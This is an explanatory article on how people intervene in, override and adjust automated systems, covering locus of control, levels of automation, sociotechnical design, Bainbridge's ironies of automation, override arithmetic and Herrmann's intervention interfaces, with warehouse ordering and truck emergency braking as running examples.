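# Human intervention in automated systems: keeping control and room for local adaptation

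## What it means to leave room for human intervention

Automation gives machines work that people used to do, such as parking a car, heating a building, setting a price or sorting job applications. Human intervention means that a person changes the course of such a process while it is running. The room for intervention depends largely on the designers. They can build a process that nobody can interfere with once it has started, or one that someone can stop, overrule or alter.

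Suppose a warehouse has software that automatically orders an item when stock runs low, and a second program that picks the supplier and books the transport. One morning the manager hears that a storm has closed the only road in, but the software has no data about the road and orders as usual. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a similar case, in which someone holds back a single order until a storm has passed and the system then carries on as before.

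The manager can act between the software's decision and the truck's departure. This gap is a *point of intervention*, a place in an automated process where a person is able and allowed to change what happens next. Cancelling the order, or replacing it with one from a supplier on the near side of the closure, is an *override*. Postponing it by two days or halving the quantity is an *adjustment*, because it keeps the software's decision in altered form. Changing the data, threshold or rule behind a decision is also an adjustment if the change covers one case or a limited time. Having the software check road reports before every order from now on would be a *reconfiguration*, a lasting change to how the system decides.

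The difference between a temporary change and a lasting one matters most when several people share a system. Herrmann gives the example of an office coffee machine with a knob for extra water. The knob might affect only one cup, but if the setting stays, the first drinker has reconfigured the machine for everyone, perhaps without noticing. A change meant to be temporary can also be dangerous if it lasts. Some truck drivers switch off their automatic distance braking when it bothers them and forget to switch it back on, which regularly causes highway accidents, according to *Intervention User Interfaces* (Schmidt and Herrmann, 2017).

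An emergency stop is a poor substitute for a point of intervention because it shuts down the whole process, and restarting may be slow and expensive. Herrmann argues that people therefore avoid it and either let the process run or use *workarounds*, unplanned ways of getting a task done. For example, the warehouse manager might phone the supplier and ask him to ignore whatever the computer sends.

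What she knows about the road is *local knowledge*: facts about a particular place, case or moment that the people there have and the system lacks. Without it, there would be much less reason to expect her intervention to help. People configure a system in advance, based on what they can foresee, and Schmidt and Herrmann argue that interventions typically meet needs that could not be foreseen. They add that developers can worry less about every possible exception if users can step in. Nazir, Kleist and colleagues (2024), who studied software built in one region and used worldwide, recommend giving users a larger role when those users are experts and when the place of use differs significantly from the place of design.

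The person on the spot can still be wrong. The manager's news about the road may be a day old, the supplier may come by another route, or the manager may be relying on a hunch rather than knowledge of local conditions.

### Two meanings of locus of control

Writers on this subject often use the phrase *locus of control*, and they don't all mean the same thing by it.

In psychology, the phrase "locus of control" goes back to Julian Rotter's monograph *Generalized expectancies for internal versus external control of reinforcement* (1966). Reinforcement here means, roughly, the outcomes of what people do. People with an internal locus of control believe these outcomes depend on their own efforts, while people with an external one attribute them to luck or powerful other people. Rotter's questionnaire has 29 items, according to UBC Sauder's *Internal-External Scale (I-E Scale)*, and each requires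 a choice between two statements. In one item, the first statement is that people's unhappiness is partly due to bad luck, and the second is that their misfortunes result from their own mistakes.

Rotter complained that people misread the idea. As Jack Mearns explains in Cal State Fullerton's *The Social Learning Theory of Julian B. Rotter*, the scale is a continuum and doesn't sort people into two types. It also measures a very general belief, which may not hold in every setting. A man who mostly blames fate can still feel in charge of his own stockroom, if he has learned from experience there that he is.

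Locus of control was one piece of a larger theory of why people act. Mearns gives its core as a formula:

BP = f(E & RV)

BP is behavior potential, the likelihood that a person will do a certain thing in a certain situation. E is expectancy, the person's own estimate of the chance that doing it will bring a given result, and RV is reinforcement value, or how much the person wants that result. The estimate may bear no relation to the real odds. In the warehouse, a manager who badly wants the order stopped but thinks the cancel button does nothing will probably not press it, even if it works. Low expectancies can also be self-perpetuating, because people who expect to fail make little effort, fail, and take the failure as confirmation.

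Interface designers mean something narrower by keeping people in control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman first drew up his list of rules for designing interfaces in 1985 and has revised it since. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) quotes the seventh rule from a 2004 edition, which tells designers to "support an internal locus of control". The University of Maryland's *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design*, which takes its text from the 2016 edition, words the rule as "Keep users in control." Shneiderman writes there that experienced users strongly want to feel that they are in charge and that the interface responds to them. He adds that they dislike surprises and get annoyed when they can't produce the result they want. He offers the rules as lessons from experience that still need validation in each field.

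Rotter's concept describes something a person carries from one job to the next, while Shneiderman's rule concerns a design, which somebody can soon change. A good cancel button might make the manager feel much more in charge of the ordering software without changing her score on Rotter's scale. Limerick and colleagues instead connect the design rule with the *sense of agency*, the experience of causing an effect through one's own action, which experimenters can measure.

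Automation makes the rule harder to follow, because people automate a process so that they don't have to direct it. Shneiderman debated this in 1997 with Pattie Maes, who favored software agents that learn a user's habits and act without prompting. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) recount the debate in the textbook chapter *Automation*. Shneiderman held that direct control lets people predict what will happen, explore, and feel in charge. Maes replied, in effect, that systems were growing too complex for people to run everything by hand. They eventually agreed that users should be able to manipulate the agents directly. Schmidt and Herrmann later adapted the rule to automated systems by asking designers to show users how an intervention affects the goals of the process and how control is divided between person and machine.

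That second request concerns more than the feeling of control. Nazir, Kleist and colleagues likewise write of a "locus of control handoff" between users and systems, meaning a shift in who has control. The feeling of control and actual control need separate terms.

### Felt control, formal authority and actual power

A warehouse manager has *felt control* over an order if she believes that what happens to it depends on her. She has *formal authority* if the company's rules let her stop or change it. She has *actual power* if her actions change the outcome, which requires a working way to intervene and enough information and time to use it sensibly.

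A person can easily have one of these without the others. Suppose her cancel button sends a request to an inbox that nobody reads. She may feel in control, and the rules may allow her to cancel, but the truck leaves anyway. Or suppose the button works, but the software places its orders at three in the morning and dispatches them within a minute. Then she has authority and a working button, but no power during the minute when an order can still be stopped. A clerk who knows her password has power without authority. A person may also feel less control than they exercise. Hornbæk and colleagues give the example of a shooting game with an over-generous aiming aid, where the player takes the shot and hits the target but may not believe that skill had anything to do with it.

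The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats it as a misconception that operators will always retain meaningful authority to override a system. Even with formal authority, some hold back because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system's recommendation later turns out to have been correct. Others feel unqualified to challenge a system that works on specialized data.

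Two British cases from the same EDPS paper show different kinds of failure. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could observe and comment, but it could not intervene because it had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

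Police in Durham had the authority that Ofqual's advisers lacked. From 2017 they used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending, but officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation. The EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool, and calls this a classic case of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong. That may be so, but frequent agreement is weak evidence by itself, because officers who weighed each case carefully would also have agreed with the tool whenever it was right. To distinguish them from officers who simply deferred, one has to look at the cases where the tool was wrong.

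### Levels of automation

How much a person can still change also depends on how far the automation goes. The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles. Fully autonomous machines for such work did not exist, so the two engineers described the stages between manual control and full automation. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

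The scale usually appears in a condensed form, which *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces and criticizes. The table below paraphrases that form and applies each level to the warehouse order.

| Level | What the computer does | What the manager can still do about the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Everything; she decides and orders herself |
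| 2 | Lists all the options | Choose any of them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose among those few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Take it or leave it |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if she approves | Withhold approval |
| 6 | Acts unless she vetoes within a set time | Veto before the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs her | Try to reverse or repair the result |
| 8 | Acts, and informs her if she asks | The same, if she thinks to ask |
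| 9 | Acts, and informs her if it decides to | The same, if she happens to find out |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores her | Nothing within the system |

Up to level 6, the manager can intervene before the order takes effect. The step from level 5 to level 6 is larger than it looks because it reverses the effect of doing nothing. An order that would have stopped at level 5 because she was busy, asleep or unsure goes out at level 6. From level 7 on, she can only repair the result, and how much that helps depends on the decision. A warehouse can send back a pallet of paint, but many decisions can't be reversed.

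A system's level number can be a poor guide to who has control. Johnson and colleagues question whether a machine that only presents options has less autonomy than one that selects, since it may have filtered the list and the person may have no other way of knowing what was available. At level 3, for example, the manager chooses freely among three suppliers, but the machine may have left out a fourth, the one with a depot on her side of the closed road. They also find a gap at level 6, where a veto matters most. In their slightly altered version of the original level, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", but the functions listed for that level don't include stopping it.

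Sheridan and Verplank meant the scale for "a single elemental decisive step", as their original title put it, and Johnson and colleagues object that researchers later applied it to whole systems. In the warehouse, for example, the decision to reorder might sit at level 6, the choice of supplier at level 8 and the loading of the truck at level 1, so no single number describes the manager's position. Sheridan and Verplank also did not intend the levels as design guidance. Hornbæk and colleagues note that the usual strategies for dividing work between people and machines (automate whatever can be automated, give each task to whoever does it best, or choose the cheapest split) may all fail to leave a human with final control, which they call the authority problem.

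### What intervention is supposed to achieve

One of the two claims that advocates make for intervention is that it keeps control with people, particularly those who have to answer for the outcome. But feeling in control, being allowed to intervene and being able to change the outcome are different things, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others. A survey in which operators report feeling in charge, for example, is weak evidence that their overrides changed anything. Operators who can change an outcome also can't necessarily improve it. The EDPS, which favors human oversight, warns that adding a person to the process doesn't by itself improve decisions, and that nobody should use that person to deflect accountability for what the system does.

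The other claim is that intervention lets people gradually adapt a general system to local conditions. Schmidt and Herrmann describe a cycle in which repeated interventions lead to a reconfiguration, either by the system itself or by its users. If the manager delays orders in every storm, the software should probably take the weather into account. Herrmann adds the conditions that the system must record interventions, people must reflect on them afterwards, and humans should make the final decision on any lasting change. He bases the concept on the literature and on examples of possible AI applications, and he claims only that intervention may help improve a system in this way.

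The second claim therefore needs evidence that people's adjustments contain real local knowledge, not just habit or nerves, and that someone turns the good ones into lasting changes. Without that knowledge, the system will learn people's mistakes. And if a manager delays the same order every winter but nobody at the company reads the log, the repeated interventions don't lead to any adaptation.

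## The theoretical case for intervention, and the difficulty at its centre

The manager in the storm can improve on the ordering software because the people who wrote it didn't plan for a closed road. Much of the theory in favor of intervention generalizes from situations like hers. Designers decide in advance what a system will do, and sooner or later conditions arise that they didn't foresee. The system will probably handle those conditions badly unless someone on the spot can finish the design.

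Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, made this argument for plants such as nuclear power stations. They described running a plant as teamwork among the designer, the automatic controls and the operators. The designer contributes through the software and the operators' training but is not there when a pipe breaks, and so "needs a representative on site". When operators face a disturbance that nobody analyzed beforehand, their work is in many respects "a completion of the system design".

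A representative has to know what the designer was trying to do. Rasmussen and Goodstein observed that operators get plenty of engineering data on how a plant works but little on why the designers built it that way. These reasons matter most when an operator is deciding whether to override an interlock, a device that blocks an action under dangerous conditions. They can be hard to recover, because the person who knew them has changed jobs and they are recorded in the minutes of an old project meeting. The warehouse manager could likewise cancel a sensible order if nobody has told her that the software orders extra stock every November because the supplier closes in December.

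Better instructions would help only up to a point, because real emergencies vary more than the categories in a manual and the equipment available depends on what is under repair. Rasmussen and Goodstein therefore wanted operators to treat instructions as recommended practice that they could adapt. But after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, some designers tried to script even the diagnosis of faults. The two researchers thought this risked "trivial answers in frequent situations and wrong answers in rare events".

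The case for human intervention has limits, because some emergencies leave too little time for human control or threaten consequences too serious to entrust to it. But designers rarely trust automatic protection fully, so they tell operators to step in if it fails. Operators then sometimes override safety actions that were correct, and these mistakes are among the hardest to predict in a safety assessment.

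### Leaving the design unfinished on purpose

If nobody can complete a design in advance, designers might do better to deliberately leave parts of it open. This idea comes from sociotechnical theory, which holds that organizations should design their technology and their working arrangements together. The theory grew out of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, founded in London in 1946. In 1976 Albert Cherns, an associate of the institute, condensed it into nine principles, which Mumford's *Socio-Technical Design* sets out.

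Under Cherns's principle of *minimal critical specification*, designers should specify everything that is essential and nothing more. A company following it might fix the warehouse's budget and fire rules but let the staff decide when to reorder paint. Another principle concerns "variances", or deviations from what the organization expects. If the organization can't eliminate them, the people who experience them should deal with them as close as possible to where they arise. The manager who hears about the road should be able to hold the truck herself, without asking head office to do it.

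Two of the other principles set conditions for this to work. Information should go first to where people need it to act, and workers should have more skills than their daily tasks require. Mumford distinguishes groups that have the authority to decide but may lack the means, such as a good information system, from groups that have both. A whole team can therefore also have formal authority without actual power.

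Cherns called his last principle *incompletion*, meaning that design never stops because new demands keep arising. *Our Evolving Heritage of STSD*, a history of sociotechnical systems design, connects this with minimal specification. Both principles keep options open for future jobholders and events nobody can yet describe.

According to *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design*, the Psych Safety website's summary of Cherns's paper, his reasons were efficiency and reliability more than morality. The summary also notes that the paper leaves open the hard particulars of any given workplace. A designer who accepts every principle still has to work out which decisions are essential.

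The historical record is discouraging but not conclusive. Many companies reorganized along these lines in the 1970s, and Mumford reports that few had any long-term success. At Volvo's Kalmar plant, where a single group assembled an entire car, the company learned that self-managing groups separated by space and time had more trouble coordinating than groups under a conventional hierarchy. Other projects ended for reasons that had little to do with efficiency. In Italy, for example, managers frightened by the economic crisis of 1974 went back to the old system partly to break the unions.

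Cherns explained where to put discretion, and the political scientist James C. Scott offered a reason why the people given it know things that planners don't. His book *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is about governments that simplify a society to manage it, for instance through censuses and standard measures. As the blog post *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) explains, Scott contrasts the general knowledge of science with *metis*, the particular knowledge that practitioners and locals have of their own environment. He defends "practical knowledge, informal processes, and improvisation in the face of unpredictability".

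Ordering software also works from a simplified picture, but the analogy with Scott's governments is limited. Simplification makes large-scale social engineering possible for a state, but in his account it becomes dangerous when combined with an overconfident ideology, an authoritarian government and a society too weak to resist. Few warehouses meet all four conditions. The inability to resist is the most relevant here, because a point of intervention gives people a small, local means of resisting a bad plan.

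### Why the backup operator may fail

Metis comes largely from practice, which automation takes away. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, worked out the consequences in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper that is still often cited. It mainly concerns process industries, where operators oversee continuous production. By an irony she meant a combination of circumstances that leads to the direct opposite of what one might expect. Strauch (2017), in a tribute that borrows her title, recounts that after Three Mile Island, managers and regulators called for removing operators to eliminate human error, and that Bainbridge was among the researchers who explained why that wouldn't work.

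Her argument starts with designers who regard operators as unreliable and try to replace them with automation. Designers also make errors, which can be a major source of trouble. They can't automate everything, so the operator is left with the tasks that designers couldn't work out how to automate. Allspaw (2013), in *A Mature Role for Automation*, describes the same kind of leftover tasks in running websites. Some are too infrequent to be worth automating, while others are too irregular or complex. The operator has to do both kinds, often with little support.

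In a highly automated plant, the operator's main remaining duties are to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with the fewest possible actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching may perform like a beginner. He may then not be able to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from his own clumsy corrections. Because he takes over only when something has gone wrong, he needs more skill than usual.

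Mental skills fade as well. People most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves better by trying things and seeing the results than from classroom lessons. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now. In manual plants, they sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over in a hurry must act on minimal information.

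It may not be enough for the operator to watch and call an expert when necessary, because the expert's skills may have faded too and watching is hard. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A designer can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automatic controls may even hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it's beyond control.

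The most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The computer takes more factors into account than the operator can, and works faster, so nobody can verify its reasoning as it goes along. The operator can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. And if human judgment wasn't good enough to make the decision, it's unclear why it should prevail when the two disagree.

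It also makes for a bad job, one that is very boring but carries a lot of responsibility. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much people value using their skills. Running the process manually would also have kept the operators in practice.

### Remedies, and failures too fast for people

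Bainbridge expected people to remain heavily involved in automated systems, so she looked for ways to make their task possible. Operators need alarms for rare events that demand quick attention, and if necessary alarms on the alarms. Automatic systems should fail obviously instead of degrading gradually. If someone has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if this means losing some of the performance for which the company bought the computer.

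To preserve skills, she suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that would be absurd, giving them practice on simulators. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence. Operators get less practice on the job when the automation works well, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

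How much a person can do also depends on how quickly the system fails. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. Where it isn't, operators can shut the process down by hand if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If there is less time, thoroughly drilled responses may give them more. But a pressurized water reactor can fail within seconds and without warning, so it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. Bainbridge concluded that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process at all.

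Later reviewers have mostly extended her argument. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, judged 34 years later that the issues she raised were still unresolved, despite the research and accident investigations since. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, add that designers often assume they can replace a person with a machine in one task without changing the rest of the work, an assumption she didn't explicitly address. In the warehouse, the software that took over ordering may also have ended the manager's weekly call to the supplier, which was how she used to hear about the roads.

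Hollnagel and Dekker also find ironies in training, procedures and design. Organizations use these to make people's work more uniform, but Hollnagel and Dekker think the systems function only because people vary what they do to fill the gaps between plan and reality. They cite a study of anesthesia teams with new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. Before each operation, staff went through an elaborate workaround to bring up what they came to call the "normal" screen, on which they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure.

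### The arithmetic of overrides

Incomplete design guarantees that some outputs will be wrong, while the ironies suggest that people may be bad at finding and fixing them. Simple arithmetic shows how good they have to be. Let W be the number of overrides that hit wrong outputs and R the number that hit right ones. Let f be the share of those wrong outputs that the overrides fix, and s the share of those right outputs that they spoil. Then:

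Net gain = W × f − R × s

Suppose the software places 1,000 orders, 900 of them right, and the manager overrides 100. Of the orders she overrides, she fixes three quarters of the wrong ones and spoils three quarters of the right ones, so f and s are both 0.75. The table shows the average result for different levels of skill at choosing which orders to override.

| Overrides of wrong orders | Overrides of right orders | Orders fixed | Orders spoiled | Orders right in the end |
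|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 45 | 30 | 915 |
| 50 | 50 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 900 |
| 20 | 80 | 15 | 60 | 855 |
| 10 (chance) | 90 | 7.5 | 67.5 | 840 |

The manager breaks even when half her overrides are of wrong orders. Only one order in ten is wrong, so she has to find wrong ones at five times the rate of chance. If only 20% of her overrides are of wrong orders, she is still twice as good as chance, but she does more harm than good. She could truthfully point to 15 orders she corrected, but she would also have spoiled 60, leaving the company 45 orders worse off.

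In general, intervention breaks even when the share of overrides applied to wrong outputs is s ÷ (f + s). Careful intervention lowers this share. If she spoils only a quarter of the right orders she touches, perhaps because she delays them by a day instead of cancelling them, she breaks even when 25% of her overrides are applied to wrong orders.

Better software makes the job harder. If 990 of the 1,000 orders are right, half her overrides must still be of wrong orders when f and s are equal, but that is now 50 times the rate she would achieve by picking orders at random. Even if she found all ten wrong orders, 100 overrides would leave only 930 orders right. She could make at most 20 without reducing the number of right orders. Someone who keeps overriding at the old rate after the software improves will therefore do harm, however good she was before.

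The formula counts every order equally, but in many systems one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose leaving a wrong order alone does ten times as much harm as spoiling a right one. With the original software, 100 random overrides would then prevent 75 units of harm and cause 67.5, so even random intervention would be better than none. This is why an emergency stop can be worth having even when most uses of it turn out to be unnecessary.

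Timing also affects the numbers. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a proposed system of air traffic control in which pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions. They asked four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher to work through imagined incidents together. In one incident, an aircraft had lost its radio near two crossing streams of traffic, and nobody knew its altitude. The group considered taking control of all incoming aircraft, then only those in front, then just issuing a warning. They agreed on none of these, and one controller suggested that the pilots had a better view than the controllers did.

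The researchers call this a double bind. A controller who steps in early must restrict many aircraft on weak evidence, while one who waits for better evidence has little time left to act. The group was small and worked from static displays without a time limit, so the study shows how experts reason about the problem but doesn't measure how often they would fail. But the trade-off follows from the formula. Suppose 40% of early overrides are applied to wrong outputs and 90% of those outputs are fixed, with s still at 0.75. A hundred overrides then produce a net loss of 9 correct outputs. If waiting raises the 40% to 80% but leaves time to fix only 20% of the wrong outputs, a hundred overrides produce a net gain of only 1.

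An alarm that signals when to step in doesn't remove this dilemma, because someone still has to set its threshold, and it typically goes off too early or too late. Dekker and Woods would prefer the machine to show continuously how much difficulty it is having, so that the person can investigate before the problem becomes urgent. They also note that intervening early removes the evidence of whether intervention was needed. Once the manager has cancelled an order, nobody learns whether the truck would have got through. She may remember the cancellation as a success, and the company can't easily tell whether to count it under W or R.

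### What each argument assumes

The arithmetic supports people who want less intervention. They argue that once automation is reliable, extra human involvement mostly adds delay and error. Some of the evidence Bainbridge collected also supports their view. In one study, a computer aid made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. Overrides also take time. If the effort of making ten overrides offsets the value of one good order, the more skilled manager's gain falls from 15 orders to 5.

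This argument works best when errors are scattered and unpredictable, but they often cluster. Suppose that on the day of the storm the software places 20 orders, of which 15 are wrong because of the road. The manager could override all 20 without studying any of them and come out 7.5 orders ahead. The software might still be 90% accurate over the year, but that average is a poor guide to the one day when she has reason to step in. A record of reliability also reflects past conditions, while the incomplete-design argument is about conditions that change.

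The incomplete-design argument doesn't show that operators will understand an event that designers failed to foresee, and a truly novel fault may baffle both. Allspaw quotes Erik Hollnagel and David Woods as saying that full automation is appropriate only where designers can anticipate every possible condition, but people can't anticipate every condition either. Because machines and supervisors are both imperfect, a company needs to know whether adding a supervisor would reduce serious mistakes. The human variability that Hollnagel and Dekker value fills gaps in a design, but it also leads people to override correct outputs. They accept this to some extent, since they want organizations to keep variability within acceptable limits.

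When Bainbridge calls the task impossible, she assumes that the person and the computer are judging the same question from much the same information. A manager who tries to recalculate the best order quantity in her head is in that position, and will probably do worse than the software. But a manager who knows the road is closed has a fact that the software lacks, so she doesn't need to be better at calculating. She would lose that advantage if the company connected the software to road reports, and would then need some other reason to intervene.

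Automation also erodes people's skills more than their access to facts of this kind. After ten years without placing an order herself, the manager can still hear a weather forecast, but she may no longer know how much paint the warehouse needs to get through a two-week closure, or which other supplier could deliver it. She would then recognize the wrong order but replace it with another bad one, which in the formula means a high W and a low f. This is a reason to let her place some orders by hand every week, even if the software would do most of them better.

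## How an intervention interface works

An *intervention interface* consists of controls and displays with which people can start, end and undo a temporary change to an automated process. It should help people find the outputs that need changing, and limit the harm from a mistaken override by keeping it short and easy to undo.

Schmidt and Herrmann proposed intervention interfaces in 2017, and their standard example is parking. In an ordinary car, the driver checks the situation and corrects the steering, accelerator or brake every 100 to 500 milliseconds. With parking assistance, she only picks a space and starts the maneuver, and an autonomous car parks itself after she has walked away. She usually has no reason to take back the finer control. But if the car heads for a spot she would rather avoid, she needs that control briefly, and then wants the car to continue by itself.

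*Intervention and EUD*, by Herrmann, Lentzsch and Degeling, defines an intervention as an unplanned action that diverts an automated process from its normal course for a limited time or a single case (EUD is end-user development, in which people who aren't programmers change their own software). Afterwards the process resumes, and people can see that it has. The paper calls the trigger for this return a resumption condition and describes it as critical wherever safety is at stake. In one of its examples, the "party button" on many central heating systems keeps the heating on for one night and lets the usual schedule resume the next day. In another, an elderly woman has a fall detector under her carpet. A fixed period would suit the detector less well, because she may want it off while her grandchildren roll about on the floor, but it has to come back on when she is alone again, whether that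 takes one hour or five. An intervention also needs a clear scope, such as the living room and not the whole house.

Ordinary controls can be ambiguous when a machine is also in charge. For example, someone in a self-driving car who presses the accelerator and then lets go might want to slow down or to hand control of the speed back to the car. Schmidt and Herrmann therefore recommend that designers show who controls what. This is one of six principles they adapted from Shneiderman's rules. The others are predictable automation, visible options, safe experimentation, easy reversal and low demands on attention. Herrmann acknowledges that no empirical study has derived requirements for intervention interfaces, and he has found single controls like the party button but no complete interface.

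The requirement that the interface take little attention can conflict with the other requirements, because a person who ignores a process most of the time may not notice when she needs to intervene. Herrmann, Schmidt and Degeling acknowledge this difficulty in *From Interaction to Intervention* and call for timely alarms. But a system can only raise an alarm about problems it can detect, and the warehouse software has no data about the closed road. The interface will help a manager who already knows about the road much more than one who doesn't.

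### Six levels of intervention

The 2017 proposal dealt with continuous processes such as driving and heating. Herrmann later extended it to decisions about single cases, such as purchase orders or insurance claims, and named the general property *intervenability*. A system has this property if its interface brings together the ways of observing and acting that an intervention may require. He sorts these into six levels, and the table gives one of his examples for each.

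| Level | What the person does | Example from real-time control | Example from case decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the process or rejects the decision | Stops automatic parking until a group of children has passed | Holds one order until a storm has passed |
| 2 | Takes over, or modifies the decision | Drives by hand until the car is past a construction site | Enters the special requirements of an emergency into the warehouse system |
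| 3 | Changes data, a threshold or a rule for the present case | Has the car go slower through a scenic landscape | Enters a rule that certain goods no longer get priority delivery |
| 4 | Changes something to see what happens | Raises the alarm threshold of a heating system whose water level fluctuates | Has the route planner avoid one route to see whether rush-hour transport gets faster |
| 5 | Sets a rule for a period or type of case still to come | Reduces the watering of a garden for some days | Delays certain types of order until the supplier has updated its warranties |
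| 6 | Intervenes in several linked processes | Delays several energy-hungry appliances until the sun is back | Holds an order until a court has decided a precedent, although other deliveries depend on it |

Herrmann orders the levels by mental effort, mainly the amount of planning involved. He takes this from action regulation theory, a psychological account of how people set goals, plan, act and process feedback. Someone who pauses a process has to decide only when it should resume. Someone who changes a threshold has to predict the effect. At level 4 she is unsure of the effect, so she must also watch the result and revise her plan. Level 5 is harder because the feedback comes late, and level 6 because a change in one process may disturb another.

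Herrmann derived the levels by analysis and didn't test them in experiments. The boundaries between them are not sharp. He gives the command "slow down" as an example of level 2 but puts driving more slowly through a landscape at level 3. The ranking also holds only if effort means planning. Steering past a construction site probably takes more concentration than raising a threshold in a boiler, even if it takes less planning.

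In one of his cases, software at an industrial plant warns that a pump needs replacing because its pressure fluctuates too much. The operator can reject the warning (level 1), raise the threshold at which fluctuations count as a defect (level 3), or put a spare pump within reach and let the old one run to find out whether the prediction was right (level 4). She can add to the level 4 test by checking whether the software, with the higher threshold, would still have warned about earlier pumps that did fail.

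The experiment gives her evidence that people in such jobs usually lack. An operator who replaces the pump at once never learns whether it would have failed. Letting the pump run is sensible only because she has a spare and a breakdown would do little harm, so this method would be unsuitable for testing a fall detector.

### Stops, workarounds and lasting changes

Unlike an emergency stop, an intervention leaves the system active in the background, so the system can resume at once and can record what the person did. Herrmann would also let the system end an intervention by itself if the intervention might lead to danger. The system could then overrule the person who is overriding it, so designers would need to be very sure that it assesses the danger correctly in situations where the person has decided not to trust it.

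A workaround changes what people do around a system without changing the system itself. When the warehouse manager phones the supplier and tells him to ignore the computer, the truck stays put, but the software still plans the week's stock as if the delivery were coming. It also has no record that she disagreed. Herrmann, Schmidt and Degeling point out that designers can't foresee the exact action in either a workaround or an intervention. With an intervention, however, they have at least expected that someone will intervene and provided a control for it.

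Intervention suits rare needs, but when the same need keeps recurring, it is better to reconfigure the system. If a car occasionally parks itself on the unprotected soil around a tree, Herrmann thinks the driver can intervene each time. If the tree is outside the driver's house and the car parks there every day, somebody should change the settings.

### The truck brake assistant

Herrmann's main example of a badly designed choice is the emergency braking system in trucks. It monitors the road ahead, usually by radar, warns the driver of a likely collision and then brakes. Seiniger (2021), in *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems (AEBS) for Heavy Vehicles*, explains that such systems typically brake one or two seconds before the predicted crash. The driver can always override an individual braking, because the prediction may be wrong.

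The older rules also allowed drivers to switch the whole system off, and it came back on automatically only when they next started the engine. In Herrmann's account, drivers do this near motorway entries, where joining cars squeeze in close ahead of the truck and the assistant brakes when the driver doesn't want it to. Drivers sometimes forget to switch it back on, and may then drive for hours without protection and come up on the end of a traffic jam. The problem at the entry lasts perhaps a minute, but drivers could only override a single braking or switch the system off for the rest of the trip.

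Herrmann would give the driver a button that interrupts the assistant for a preset time. The assistant then switches itself back on and signals that it is active again, so the driver doesn't have to remember to reactivate it.

It is less clear that forgetting is the main problem. Herrmann cites a report from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, *Lkw-Notbremsassistenzsysteme*, but Seiniger, Heinl and colleagues (2020) had no reliable figures in it on how often drivers switch the system off, because they had no legal means of collecting them. They had one closely studied crash in which the system had probably been off. They suggested that some drivers misunderstand the system, and that others fear it will brake when they close up on the truck ahead to gain speed in its slipstream before overtaking. According to the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, investigators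 of German crashes involving new trucks found the system switched off, and drivers apparently do this regularly so that they can follow more closely (ETSC, 2022).

A timer on the button would help a driver who forgets to end an intervention, but a driver who wants to tailgate will press the button again whenever the time runs out, unless the design limits how often he can. Herrmann, Schmidt and Degeling suggest such a limit. For shared processes in general, they also suggest requiring two people to start an intervention but only one to end it. This would rarely be practical in a truck, where the driver is usually alone.

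The institute's researchers also tested whether drivers have good reason to switch the system off. They rented a truck with one of the most advanced systems available and drove it for about 1,300 kilometers, mostly on motorways. The system gave five warnings and never braked wrongly. The researchers thought three of the warnings could count as false because there was no real danger. A road sign beside a gentle bend probably set off one of these. They recorded no false warnings on motorways outside roadworks. They found that a truck closing up before overtaking gains on the one ahead so slowly that the system was very unlikely to react. Some drivers may therefore be switching it off to prevent braking that wouldn't have happened. However, the researchers tested only one truck, and they estimated that they would have needed to drive well over 10,000 kilometers to learn much about false braking,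 which is about ten times rarer than a warning.

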